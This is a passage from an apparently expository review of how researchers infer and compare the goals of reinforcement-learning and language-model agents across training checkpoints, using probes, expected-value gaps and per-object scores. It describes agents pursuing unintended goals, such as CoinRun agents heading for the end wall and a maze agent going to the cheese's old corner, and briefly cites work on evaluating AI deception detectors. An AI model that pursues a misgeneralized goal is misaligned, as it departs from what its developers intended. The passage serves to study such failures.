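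However, this method assumes an agent that acts optimally for one fixed set of rewards, and Arghal and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents. It also finds rewards only for the states in the experimenter's description of the environment. If the description includes the agent's position but not the coin's, the experimenter could mistake a goal of reaching the coin for a goal of reaching a particular place.

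### Better knowledge can change choices

An agent may choose differently because it has learned something, while its goal stays the same. Suppose that an agent values the coin at 1 and the end wall at 0.6. At the early checkpoint, it expects to reach the coin in 50% of attempts and the wall in 90%. The expected value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the coin and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the wall, so the agent goes to the wall. If it later learns to make a difficult jump and expects to reach the coin in 90% of attempts, the coin's expected value rises to 0.9, and the agent goes to the coin instead. A researcher who looked only at the choices would wrongly conclude that the objective had changed.

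The researcher can reduce this problem by using only levels where both checkpoints reliably reach each outcome when it is the only one available. This equalizes ability, but the agent may still be wrong about what it can do or where things are. Arghal and colleagues compared the language model's moves with the grid their probe decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. If the probe is accurate, many apparent departures from the goal were mistakes about the grid.

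Okcu and colleagues try to account for beliefs directly. They estimate how much worse the model's move a is than the best available move, given what the model seems to believe:

gap = maxₐ′ Σₛ q(s) v(s, a′) − Σₛ q(s) v(s, a)

Here q(s) is the probability of state s according to a probe, and v(s, a) is the estimated value of the state reached by making move a from s. If the best move has an expected value of 0.9 and the model chooses one worth 0.6, the gap is 0.3. On average, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterward, although the probes had become less accurate at locating the agent.

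But the values in this formula also come from the model's moves. They correctly predicted only 45.2% of moves in new states after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves, and Okcu and colleagues don't regard them as the model's true values. More generally, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. They can then explain a surprising choice by changing their view of either one. Intervening on the candidate goal feature can help, but only if the feature affects how much the agent values an outcome and not how likely it thinks the outcome is.

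### Networks with several goals

A network may also have no single goal to preserve. The maze agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner where the cheese used to be. Using three distances in the maze, Mini and colleagues could predict where it would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. They conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts.

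Different parts of one system can even favor different outcomes. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that learned to estimate future reward and guided the first part's training. The critic gave the highest value to positions next to the end wall, but the agent moved past them. Language models show something similar on a small scale. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

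An agent can have several goals and still choose coherently. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, the difference between the two scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. For such an agent, a reviewer could compare the whole list of scores between checkpoints instead of asking about one goal. The scores would show a change in how strongly the agent favors the coin over the wall, even if its features for both stayed the same.
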